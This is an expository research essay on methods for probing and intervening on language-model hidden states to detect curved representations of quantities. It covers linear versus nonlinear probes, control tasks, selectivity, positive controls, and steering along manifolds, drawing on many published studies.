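Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black and white to whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes reached an accuracy of 99.6% with the new labels, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

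A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour is then the product mt, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the model stores m and t along separate directions, no weighted sum of them gives the product, and the best one classifies only three of the four combinations correctly. An MLP can compute the product, so it can recover the colour even though the model doesn't store it directly.

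The score of 75% is also close to what a probe would get if it could recognise only empty squares. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the hidden states along their linear directions and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10, about the same as with the earlier nonlinear method. So the model used the linear code, and the nonlinear code that Li and colleagues inferred resulted from the labels.

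A researcher can make the same mistake with quantities, by probing for the calendar year in a model that instead represents how long ago that year was. GPT-2 could well be such a model, because its vectors for years match the logarithm of the time before 2019 better than they match the years themselves.

### When a nonlinear probe finds little more

In many studies, replacing the linear probe with an MLP hardly changes the result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probed four models for whether medical statements were true. It reported AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (0.5 at chance). MLP probes raised the AUROC by 0.037 on average, but the gain was clear in only one of 16 conditions. In *MedProb* (2026), an MLP changed the average accuracy on questions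 about medical images from 81.4% to 81.6% in one model and from 81.3% to 80.9% in another.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed for angles and directions. Nonlinear probes were more accurate overall than linear ones, but accuracy rose and fell over the same layers with both, so the conclusions stayed the same.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) offers a stronger test of absence because it also ran the MLP on the baseline. The study probed CLIP, a model that links images to text, for spatial relations such as "left of". At the last layer, an MLP raised the paper's score only from 0.066 to 0.086, while a linear probe on a list of the words in the sentence scored 0.359. The MLP did worse than the linear probe on these word lists, so comparing the MLP only with its own baseline would have understated how well the words alone predict the relation.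 Together with a separate test at the word that names the relation, the result suggests that the final token had lost this information.

An MLP can also do much worse than a linear probe. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested whether probes can detect false answers in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, from a model's hidden states. In Mistral, the AUROC was 0.893 with a linear probe and 0.699 with an MLP. An MLP can represent any linear function, so its lower score must come from the training or the amount of data. When both kinds of probe fail, the MLP may have failed for one of these reasons too.

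For this reason, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) included a positive control when it tested whether models internally register that a statistic in a source is impossible. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another scored close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56 for linear probes and 0.53 to 0.55 for MLPs. In the control, which used the same procedure to detect information about a source's methodology, MLPs did transfer across subjects, with an AUROC of 0.67 in one model and 0.84 in the other. But linear probes scored 0.83 and 0.92, so the MLPs were not very sensitive detectors. Within a single subject area, probes for impossible statistics reached 0.995 in one of the models. The results are therefore evidence against a code that works across subjects, but not against the presence of the information.

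Whether an MLP probe does better than a linear one can depend on the target. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B before it answered mathematics problems, with its reasoning effort set to high. For predicting the share of attempts that would succeed, the rank correlation fell from 0.40 with a linear probe to 0.11 with an MLP. But the MLP was better at predicting whether the most common of five answers would be right, raising the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76. The two tests used somewhat different sets of problems, but a researcher who had tried only the success rate would have concluded that nonlinear probes didn't help.

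A model may use a code even when every available probe fails to read it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming an object's colour. In ten of 72 combinations of model and task, the vector changed the model's behaviour, but a standard tool couldn't read the answer from the hidden states. An MLP recovered the answer in five of these cases, but no decoder could read it in the other five.

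### What a negative report should contain

"The model doesn't represent this quantity" is a claim about every possible code, and no set of probes can establish it. A report can defend a narrower claim about which codes it would have found. To support that claim, it should give:

- every target, including rescaled versions of the quantity and its separate digits
- the results for all layers and token positions, with a new probe for each
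- the number of distinct values as well as the number of sentences, and which values were left out of training
- the range of regularization strengths, and the scores for different amounts of training data
- at least one score for approximate agreement and one for exact agreement
- the results of a linear probe, a probe built for the suspected curve and a general nonlinear probe, each with its own baseline

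The report also needs a positive control, in which the researcher plants a curve of known strength in the data and checks whether the same procedure finds it. For a circle with a period of 10, the researcher chooses two random directions u and v, at right angles and of length one, and changes each hidden state h(a) to

h′(a) = h(a) + r·[cos(2πb/10)·u + sin(2πb/10)·v].

Here the researcher shuffles the numbers to give each number a stand-in, so that b stands in for a. The probe has to predict the last digit of b. If the circle used a itself, the model's information about a could help the probe, and the control would look too successful.

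The researcher then repeats the whole analysis with increasing values of r. The planted circle's strength is its variance, r², as a share of the total variance. The smallest strength at which the probe succeeds is the detection limit, and the researcher can then report that the analysis would have found a circle at least that strong.

In an ideal case, this limit is low. If the rest of the hidden state varies equally in all of its 4,096 directions and the probe has learned the circle's plane exactly, the probe will identify 95% of last digits once r is 6.3 times the standard deviation in a single direction. Such a circle accounts for about 1% of the total variance. In practice, the probe has to learn the plane from limited data, and hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so researchers have to measure the limit.

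The control also helps distinguish a weak signal from a badly chosen target. If the circle is made larger, a classifier can eventually read the last digit, but a regression that predicts the whole value of b will stay near an R² of 0.006 at any size. If a probe misses even a very large planted curve, more data won't help, and the researcher should change the target or the type of probe.

A planted circle is easier to find than many real codes because it lies in the same plane in every sentence. If the real code's subspace changes with the task, as Hu and colleagues found, the control needs a circle planted in a different plane for each task.

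### A perfect linear score on a helix

A successful linear probe can also mislead, because the representation may still be curved. A probe can read a number perfectly from a noiseless helix, because the number is one of the helix's components. Its R² is 1 even if the helix's circular components account for 99% of the variance, so the score shows only that one direction tracks the number. Gurnee and colleagues' curve for character counts is a real example of a curved representation that a linear probe can read.

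Comparing a linear probe with an MLP doesn't solve this problem, because an MLP can't improve on a linear probe that is already perfect. The MLP result of Zhu and colleagues is therefore compatible with both a helix and a line.

Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, found a similar gap in embeddings from major providers. Linear models recovered the numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, but principal components explained less than 40% of the variance in the embeddings. They interpret this as substantial noise. We can't tell from a high probe score whether the remaining variance is noise or further structure related to the number.

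To test whether a model represents numbers along a line, a researcher has to predict the hidden states from the number, as in the earlier comparison of rival shapes. If subtracting the fitted line leaves a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, the representation is more than a line.

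## What follows when a nonlinear probe succeeds

A flexible probe can give the right answer without reading it from the model. Suppose that at the end of "12 × 5 =", a hidden state contains 12 along one direction and 5 along another, and the model has not yet multiplied them. An MLP probe can learn to multiply and output 60, even though the hidden state doesn't contain 60. A linear probe can't multiply, but it can return 17 for "12 + 5 =" by adding the values along the two directions, even if the model hasn't added them.

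A probe can also memorize labels. If the hidden states for 42 are similar in every sentence, the probe can learn to recognize 42 and return whatever label the researcher attached to it. The standard tests for memorization come from work on grammar in 2019 and 2020.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They used 45 tags, such as singular noun. They then made a control task by drawing a random tag for each distinct word and giving it to every occurrence of that word. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

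| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP could have reached most of its score by memorizing words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to ten hidden units lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points and nearly quadrupled its selectivity.

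Selectivity also depends on the representation. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe can rely more on memorizing them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task measures the probe at all. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on one such task, which made it seem the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

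In an extreme case, a classifier predicts which number from 0 to 99 a hidden state represents, and the control task shuffles the labels, so that 42 becomes 17, for example. The classifier treats its hundred classes as interchangeable, so it does equally well on both tasks, and its selectivity is zero however well the model represents numbers. The control is useful only if the real labels have a structure that random labels lack, such as the same label for all numbers that end in 7, or the order of the labels in a regression.

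Random labels also test only for memorization. An MLP probe that multiplies 12 and 5 itself would succeed on new pairs of numbers and fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity shows that the representation encodes the property. To test whether the probe does the computing, a researcher can train it to predict a result that the model has no reason to compute. If the prompt is "12 + 5 =" and the probe predicts *a* + 3*b* as well as it predicts *a* + *b*, its success on *a* + *b* isn't evidence that the model has added the numbers.

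### Whether probes should be simple

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H is entropy in bits. A probe's expected log loss is never lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorization is part of knowing a language.

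Pimentel and colleagues' own theory implies a limit on what this approach can show about a representation. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the text does. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly as much. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

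The last digit of a random number from 0 to 99 carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If each number has its own distinct vector, the vectors contain all 3.32 bits, whether they form a circle or are random. So a claim about a curve is a claim about how easy that information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying ease of extraction, but leave it to others to define.

They also propose using the information that the word alone provides as a baseline. For parts of speech, they extracted more information from the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer, than from fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For quantities, the equivalent baseline is a lookup table of number tokens. No hidden state can beat a perfect table at giving the last digit of a single-token number, but a hidden state can beat the table at giving a sum, because the sum depends on other tokens. *An information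 theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is randomized.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a compromise that allows any probe but measures how much effort it needs. Imagine two people have the same hidden states, and one has to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels, the sender transmits a first block at log₂ K bits per label. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. If the probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The description length is the total number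 of bits sent.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 last digits to send, and two probes both end up giving the correct digit a probability of 0.95. If the first probe stays at chance for 100 labels before reaching this level, those labels take 332 bits and the other 900 take 0.074 bits each, for a total of about 399. If the second stays at chance for 800 labels, the total is about 2,672. The second description is almost seven times as long, even though the final accuracy is the same.

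In Voita and Titov's experiments on the first layer of ELMo, an MLP scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, while the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. At the input layer, the MLP was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter description, at 173 kilobits against 302. Description length was also more stable than accuracy when the probe's size changed. But a short description doesn't rule out that the probe computes the answer itself, because a probe can learn to add two numbers from very few examples.

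### How recent studies use selectivity

*Steerable but Not Decodable* used a control task to avoid a false claim. It counted an MLP probe as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked tokens. For object colours, the probe scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models. But a control probe with shuffled answers scored between 0.88 and 0.99, so the paper rejected all six results. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could put the common ones in its top ten without using the hidden state.

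For the same reason, the rejected results are poor evidence that the information is absent. If a probe can score 0.88 while ignoring its input, information about colour has almost no room to raise the score. Three of the study's five cases in which no decoder could read the answer involve object colours, so they need a stricter score, such as whether the top-ranked colour is correct. The test set also contained only 17 of the 85 objects, so the control's lead amounts to only one or two objects.

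The control is more informative when a task has more possible answers. When Gemma-2-9B-IT had to give the first letter of a word, the probe scored 0.91 and the control scored 0.35.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared linear and MLP probes across 25 models and six languages. The probes predicted a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. Selectivity was the probe's accuracy on these tasks minus its accuracy on a control task that gave each word form a random label. In English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, MLPs were mostly no more selective than linear probes, and often less. In Turkish, MLPs were more selective in several model families, especially for base forms, which means the extra flexibility helped more with real labels than with random ones.

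Lower selectivity doesn't imply that an MLP probe's extra capacity captures spurious correlations, although Li and Subramani take it as a sign of this. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the large MLP was 21.5 points less selective than the linear probe, entirely because it scored higher on random tags. It was also slightly more accurate on real tags. Its score on random tags makes that accuracy weaker evidence that it was reading genuine information, but it may still have been doing so.

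Base forms also had low selectivity. At the input layer of Llama-3-8B, a linear probe identified 86.4% of them, but its selectivity was −0.3 points. Identifying base forms is similar to naming a hundred numbers, because a probe has to learn each one separately, much as it has to learn random labels. By contrast, halfway through the same model, the linear probe for inflection had 97.4% accuracy and a selectivity of 48.2 points.

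Researchers can also build a control task around a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes outperformed this second control, by a mean AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers could adapt the first control to numbers by giving all numbers of the same length one random label, which would show how much a probe gains from length.

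A running count needs a different control, because it rises with position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another. For character counts, this would mean labelling each line with the counts from a different line. The false counts still rise along the line, so the control shows how well a probe can do from position alone. On the study's bracket-matching task, the control probes were right about 24% of the time, as position alone predicts, while probes trained on the true labels were always right.

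### Holding out numbers, ranges and digits

As with fitted curves, testing a probe on new sentences is not enough if they contain the same numbers as the training sentences. Consider two noiseless codes for the numbers 0 to 99. In one, each number has its own direction, at right angles to the others. In the other, the numbers lie on a circle with a period of 10. A linear classifier has to identify the last digit, and the control task gives each number a random digit:

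| Code | Last digit, new sentences | Random digit, new sentences | Last digit, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction for each number | 100% | 100% | about 10% |
| Circle with a period of 10 | 100% | at most 27% on average | 100% |

Testing the probe on numbers left out of its training can show whether the model gives each number its own direction or places the numbers on a circle, but testing it on new sentences can't. If each number has its own direction, the probe learns nothing about 42 from the other numbers. On the circle, 42 is at the same point as 32 and 52, so the probe can learn about 42 from them.

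The first row shows the problem with Cacioli's probe, which had far more weights than values to fit. When the numbers' vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any labels, so its perfect score is no stronger evidence than an MLP's. Adding more sentences doesn't help if each number's vector is nearly the same in all of them.

Testing a probe on numbers absent from its training data can reveal memorization without random labels. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible accuracy on a random-label control is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Control accuracy therefore falls to chance when every test number is new. *Steerable but Not Decodable* split its data by unique input, so no test input appeared in training. Of the 591 probes that fitted their training data almost perfectly, 426 scored below 0.10 on new inputs.

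A probe for size can interpolate single held-out numbers as easily as a fitted curve can, so a researcher should hold out a whole range, for example by training on 0 to 59 and testing on 60 to 99. A probe should pass this test if it reads the number from a straight line, or the last digit from a circle that repeats every ten numbers. Failure is harder to interpret with an MLP, which may behave erratically outside its training range, so it helps to hold out a range in the middle too.

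The number of held-out values matters more than the number of sentences. Twenty held-out values in 50 sentences each give 1,000 test examples, but only 20 separate tests of whether the probe generalizes to new values. The sentences should also be new, so that the probe can't rely on wording from its training sentences.

### A general probe or a circular one

If an MLP can predict the last digit from the hidden state, then some function of the hidden state gives the digit. With 4,096 inputs, 256 hidden units and ten outputs, the MLP has about 1.05 million parameters and can fit many different arrangements of the digits. A circular probe has only 8,194 parameters. It computes two weighted sums that have to match the cosine and sine of the digit's angle, so it tests the more specific claim that the hidden states contain a plane in which the digits lie in order and evenly spaced around a circle.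 If the MLP succeeds and the circular probe fails, the digit is readable, but there is no evidence for that circle.

The circular probe has to be tested on digits left out of its training data, as well as on new numbers. If the model gives each last digit its own direction, at right angles to the other nine, a linear map can send these ten directions to any ten points, including points on a circle. The probe will also work on new numbers whose last digits were in its training data. Levy and Geva's test on 200 unseen numbers can't rule out this arrangement, since all ten digits occurred in the training numbers.

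To tell the two codes apart, the researcher leaves every number ending in 7 out of training and includes equally many examples of each other final digit. If the digits lie on a circle, the other nine determine the two weighted sums, and the probe places 7 correctly. If each digit has its own direction, a regularized probe gives the unseen direction no weight and outputs only its constant term, which is the average of the nine training points. Because all ten points on the circle average to zero, this average lies directly opposite 7, on the same side as 2, so the probe decodes 7 as 2.

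A control task for shape is to train the same probe with the digits in a scrambled order around the circle. There are 181,440 possible orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same order. If the model represents each digit with its own direction, every order works equally well on new numbers. If it represents the digits only as points on a circle, the true order works much better than most others.

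### What no probe score can show

A probe can be almost perfect while the model gives wrong answers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* gave models a written series of turns and asked what they would see at the end. Probes read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers of Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the models answered only 19% and 49% of the questions correctly. Because the text states each turn, the probes show that this information is still available, but not whether the model fails to use it or makes a mistake at a later step.

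Editing the hidden state doesn't show whether the model uses the representation if the researcher then measures the result with the same probe, as Bassi and Tomar did. Li and Subramani acknowledge the same limitation in their work. When they added vectors for a different inflection to the hidden states, the probe's prediction changed at least 98% of the time in most models.

Even a perfect probe score can't show that a model uses a curve. Suppose a researcher changes only the weights after layer 10 of a trained model, so that the later layers ignore the curve. The hidden states at layer 10 don't change for the same inputs, so every probe there gets the same score as before.

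## Moving the model along the curve and watching its output

If editing a hidden state changes the model's output, some aspect of the edit caused the change, but it may not have been the curve. Isolating the curve's effect requires comparing several edits that differ in one respect at a time.

### Five matched edits

Suppose a model has to complete "Two days from Monday is". The researcher stores its hidden state h at "Monday", then runs the same sentence with "Friday" and stores h′. P is the projection onto the subspace that holds the weekday curve, so Ph is the part of h inside that subspace. Q is the projection onto a random subspace with equally many dimensions. The researcher also fits a curve and a straight line to the projected states, which gives each day a point c on the curve and a point l on the line. There are then five ways to insert Friday into the run about Monday:

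| Edit | New hidden state |
|---|---|
| Whole state | h′ |
| Curve's subspace | h − Ph + Ph′ |
| Point on the curve | h − Ph + c(Friday) |
| Point on the line | h − Ph + l(Friday) |
| Random subspace | h − Qh + Qh′ |

All five use the same layer, token and sentences. The second, third and fourth also replace the same dimensions and leave the same remainder, so they differ only in what they insert. The curve and the line should be fitted without Friday.

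The random subspace is a weak control by itself. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries and the subspace has two dimensions, an edit within it moves the state by only about 2% of the distance between h and h′. The researcher should therefore add a random edit that moves the state as far as the curve edit does.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of edits after which the model gives the predicted answer, here "Sunday". A finer measure is the change in the logits, the scores that the model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. In an ideal case, the edits have these effects:

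| What the later layers use | Whole state | Curve's subspace | Curve point | Line point | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the day at this token | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| The day, from outside the subspace | works | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| The subspace, but not the fitted shape | works | works | fails | fails | fails |
| One evenly spaced direction in the subspace | works | works | works | works | fails |
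| The position on the curve | works | works | works | fails | fails |

The last two rows differ only in the line edit, so a study without it can't show whether the bend matters. Cacioli's intervention, by contrast, moved hidden states only along a straight direction, never along a curve.

If the model reads a position on a circle, the line edit should fail in a recognisable way. With Monday to Sunday spaced equally around the circle, starting with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at 51°, the best straight line through the seven days passes through the centre. Its points for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all lie at 64°, those for Friday, Saturday and Sunday lie at 244°, and Thursday's is at the centre. A model that picks the nearest day by angle would treat the first three as Tuesday and the last three as Saturday, so it would be right for two of the seven days.

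If the model instead reads a single direction that represents the quantity linearly, the line edit works as well as the curve edit, because the regression preserves the component along that direction. If the direction stores the quantity's logarithm, the points on the line must be spaced logarithmically for this to hold.

### Testing whether two dimensions are two features

If a plane of hidden states contains two unrelated one-dimensional features, a circle is the wrong unit to patch. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it in either of two ways. The feature is separable if the two coordinates are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. It is a mixture if it combines features that are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

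Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so two scores measure how close they come. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, minimised over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line in the plane, where "close" means within a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. A high share suggests a mixture, because each feature in a mixture is often zero.

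They applied these tests to GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few vectors in a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and scored the planes within each group. The weekday plane had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Out of 1,000 groups, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined.

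The tests are evidence against splitting the plane into separate features, but they can't rule out that smoothness alone produces the shape. PCA produces a parabola from any smoothly ordered data, and on that parabola the first coordinate determines the second, so the two are strongly dependent there as well. Engels and colleagues also note that their definitions are purely statistical and don't involve interventions.

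### Patching the weekday and month circles

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts about weekdays and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, which is about chance, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the task.

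One experiment in Llama and Mistral used a linear probe trained to map the five leading principal components to a point on a circle. The experimenters inserted the point for another day or month and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all prompts, which removed any copies of the original day or month that might be stored there. For comparison, they replaced the whole state, replaced only the five components, or replaced the whole state with the average.

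In early layers, the circle edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole state, especially for weekdays. It usually did better than replacing five components, but this comparison is not matched, because the five-component edit left the rest of the state unchanged, and that remainder could still encode the original day. The effects disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

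The circle probe was trained on the correct days, so its plane might fit those labels without being the one the model uses. Engels and colleagues checked this with a plane from a sparse autoencoder for Mistral. They found the plane without weekday labels, though they used labels to place the days within it. At layer 8, the edit brought the logit difference between the original and intended answers (lower is better) to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle probe. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the layer-8 probe had no useful effect (0.03).

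These comparisons don't include a straight line or a random subspace, but another experiment partly makes up for this. Engels and colleagues inserted points from across the plane at layer 5 of Mistral, from the circle's centre out to twice its radius, and recorded the model's answer for each. They conclude that the angle encodes the day.

If the plane divides into seven equal sectors, one per day, no straight line in the plane can cross all of them. A line through the centre has points at only two angles, and any other line covers less than 180°, so it crosses at most five sectors. This is good evidence that Mistral uses both dimensions. But it doesn't show that the model needs points to lie on the circle, because the answer also depends on the angle at other distances from the centre.

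### Steering along the curve or straight across

In steering, the researcher moves the hidden state from one value to another in small steps and watches the output at each one. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two routes between values in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and steered the hidden state of the final token at layer 28 of 32.

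For each answer, they averaged the hidden states across all questions with that answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages, using 64 principal components. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they steered between pairs of answers in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line.

To measure how far an output p was from the model's ordinary outputs, they used the distance −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where q is the nearest point on the output curve. The distance is zero if p equals q. They added it up over the 50 steps:

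| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total distance, steering straight | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

On average, the straight route produced outputs about 2.8 times as far from ordinary ones as the curve did. Along the curve, probability moved in order from one day to the next. On the straight route, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and tokens unrelated to the question sometimes became more likely than any day.

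The circular arrangement of the days explains much of this. Tuesday and Friday are 154° apart, so the midpoint of the straight route between them is only 0.22 radii from the centre. Measured by angle, 71% of the straight route is closest to Tuesday or Friday, compared with a third of the arc. On the straight route, the state therefore passes Wednesday and Thursday quickly and near the centre, where the signal for every day is weak.

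For weekdays, the curve and the straight route differ less than the ratio suggests. Spread over 50 steps, the totals correspond to a typical overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) of 0.99 on the curve and 0.98 on the straight route, so most of the straight route must give nearly ordinary outputs. For ages, the overlaps are 0.90 and 0.76.

The two routes also differ in how much of the hidden state they replace. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 principal components when steering along the curve, keeping the rest of each prompt's hidden state, but replaced the whole state when steering straight. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from erasing the rest of the state. A matched comparison would follow the straight route within the same 64 components.

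#### Searching for a path from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce it, starting from a straight line and adjusting 32 principal components. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, their R² with that curve was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

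This is better evidence than the steering scores, because the search could have found other states with the same outputs. But two choices favour the curve. For months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty on states whose length differed from the lengths at the two ends of the path. A straight route across a ring passes through shorter states if the ring is centred near zero, so the penalty could push the path outwards. The search for weekdays had no such penalty, so the weekday result is the most convincing. The R² also does not count any departure from the curve in directions where the curve hardly extends.

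Wurgaft and colleagues placed unrelated nouns on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words over it. The hidden states formed a curved sheet, and steering along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted position on that axis with little effect on the other. The grid existed only in the prompt, so how often these nouns appear together in the training text can't explain the sheet.

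#### Short steps between neighbours

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested more quantities with a simpler method. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they sorted each quantity into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the hidden states in each bin, and moved the hidden state in straight steps from each average to the next. For example, they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" after the prompt "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably.

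Short steps between neighbouring points stay close to a curve. With ten evenly spaced points on a circle, the midpoint between two neighbours is at 95% of the radius. But a straight line would also produce smooth changes in the output, and Bhalla and colleagues list temperature and age as lines. The experiment is evidence that the model responds to these directions, but it doesn't test whether the curvature matters, because it lacks a straight route between distant values or a random control.

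### Steering a mean without changing the spread

Straight-line steering can also unintentionally change a second quantity. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Its hidden states traced one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation held at 100, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 with the mean held at 500.

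Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the mean from 300 to 500 by editing the last layer's hidden state. Adding half the difference between the average states for 700 and 300 moved the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving the state along a curve through the average states for the means in between kept the spread much closer to 100. They show these results in plots and give no table of values.

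The widening is not something that every straight route would cause. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logit of a number x is, up to a constant,

xμ/σ² − x²/(2σ²).

If σ is fixed, this changes linearly with μ. A model could therefore place all these distributions on a straight line in logit space, and the point halfway between means of 300 and 700 would give a mean of 500 with the same spread. In Llama-3.2-1B, the halfway state gave a different distribution, so the states for different means can't lie on such a line.

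But the model also makes wide predictions without any editing, after the evidence changes. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens. The straight edit left the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but we can't tell from the wide predictions alone whether it reached a state that never occurs without editing.

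These edits also came after the last layer, where only a rescaling and one matrix separate the hidden state from the logits. The shape of the states there closely reflects the shape of the outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model estimates the mean.

### Edited states that the model never produces

Most of the edits above risk creating an off-manifold hidden state, meaning one unlike any that the model produces on ordinary text. Replacing only the state's component in the curve's subspace can leave a state that encodes Friday in one place and Monday in another. Setting the rest of the state to an average avoids this conflict, but no prompt produces that average either.

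An edit that changes the length of a hidden state can also affect the parts it didn't target, because Llama and Mistral models rescale each hidden state to a standard size before every attention and MLP step. If an edit removes a part that accounts for three quarters of the squared length, the state becomes half as long, and the rescaling then makes everything that remains twice as large as it would have been without the edit.

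Off-manifold states can make a real mechanism look absent. The points of the best straight line through a circle lie inside it, so the line edit may fail because the state is unusually short rather than because the model needs the second dimension. To check, the researcher can stretch each line point out to the circle's radius without changing its angle. If the model then gives the predicted answer, the original edit failed because the state was too short. The researcher can also check whether each edited state is farther from the nearest ordinary state than ordinary states usually are from each other.

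An off-manifold state can also make a mechanism appear where there is none.

### Trained subspaces and dormant pathways

This danger is greatest when the researcher chooses a subspace for its effect on the output, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, such as "it stores the starting day, then adds the duration". The researcher pairs prompts and works out what the answer to one should be if its starting day came from the other. For "Two days from Monday is" and "Three days from Friday is", replacing Monday with Friday in the first prompt should give "Sunday".

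DAS then rotates both hidden states with a matrix R, swaps their first k coordinates and rotates back:

h\* = Rᵀ(D·R·h′ + (I − D)·R·h),

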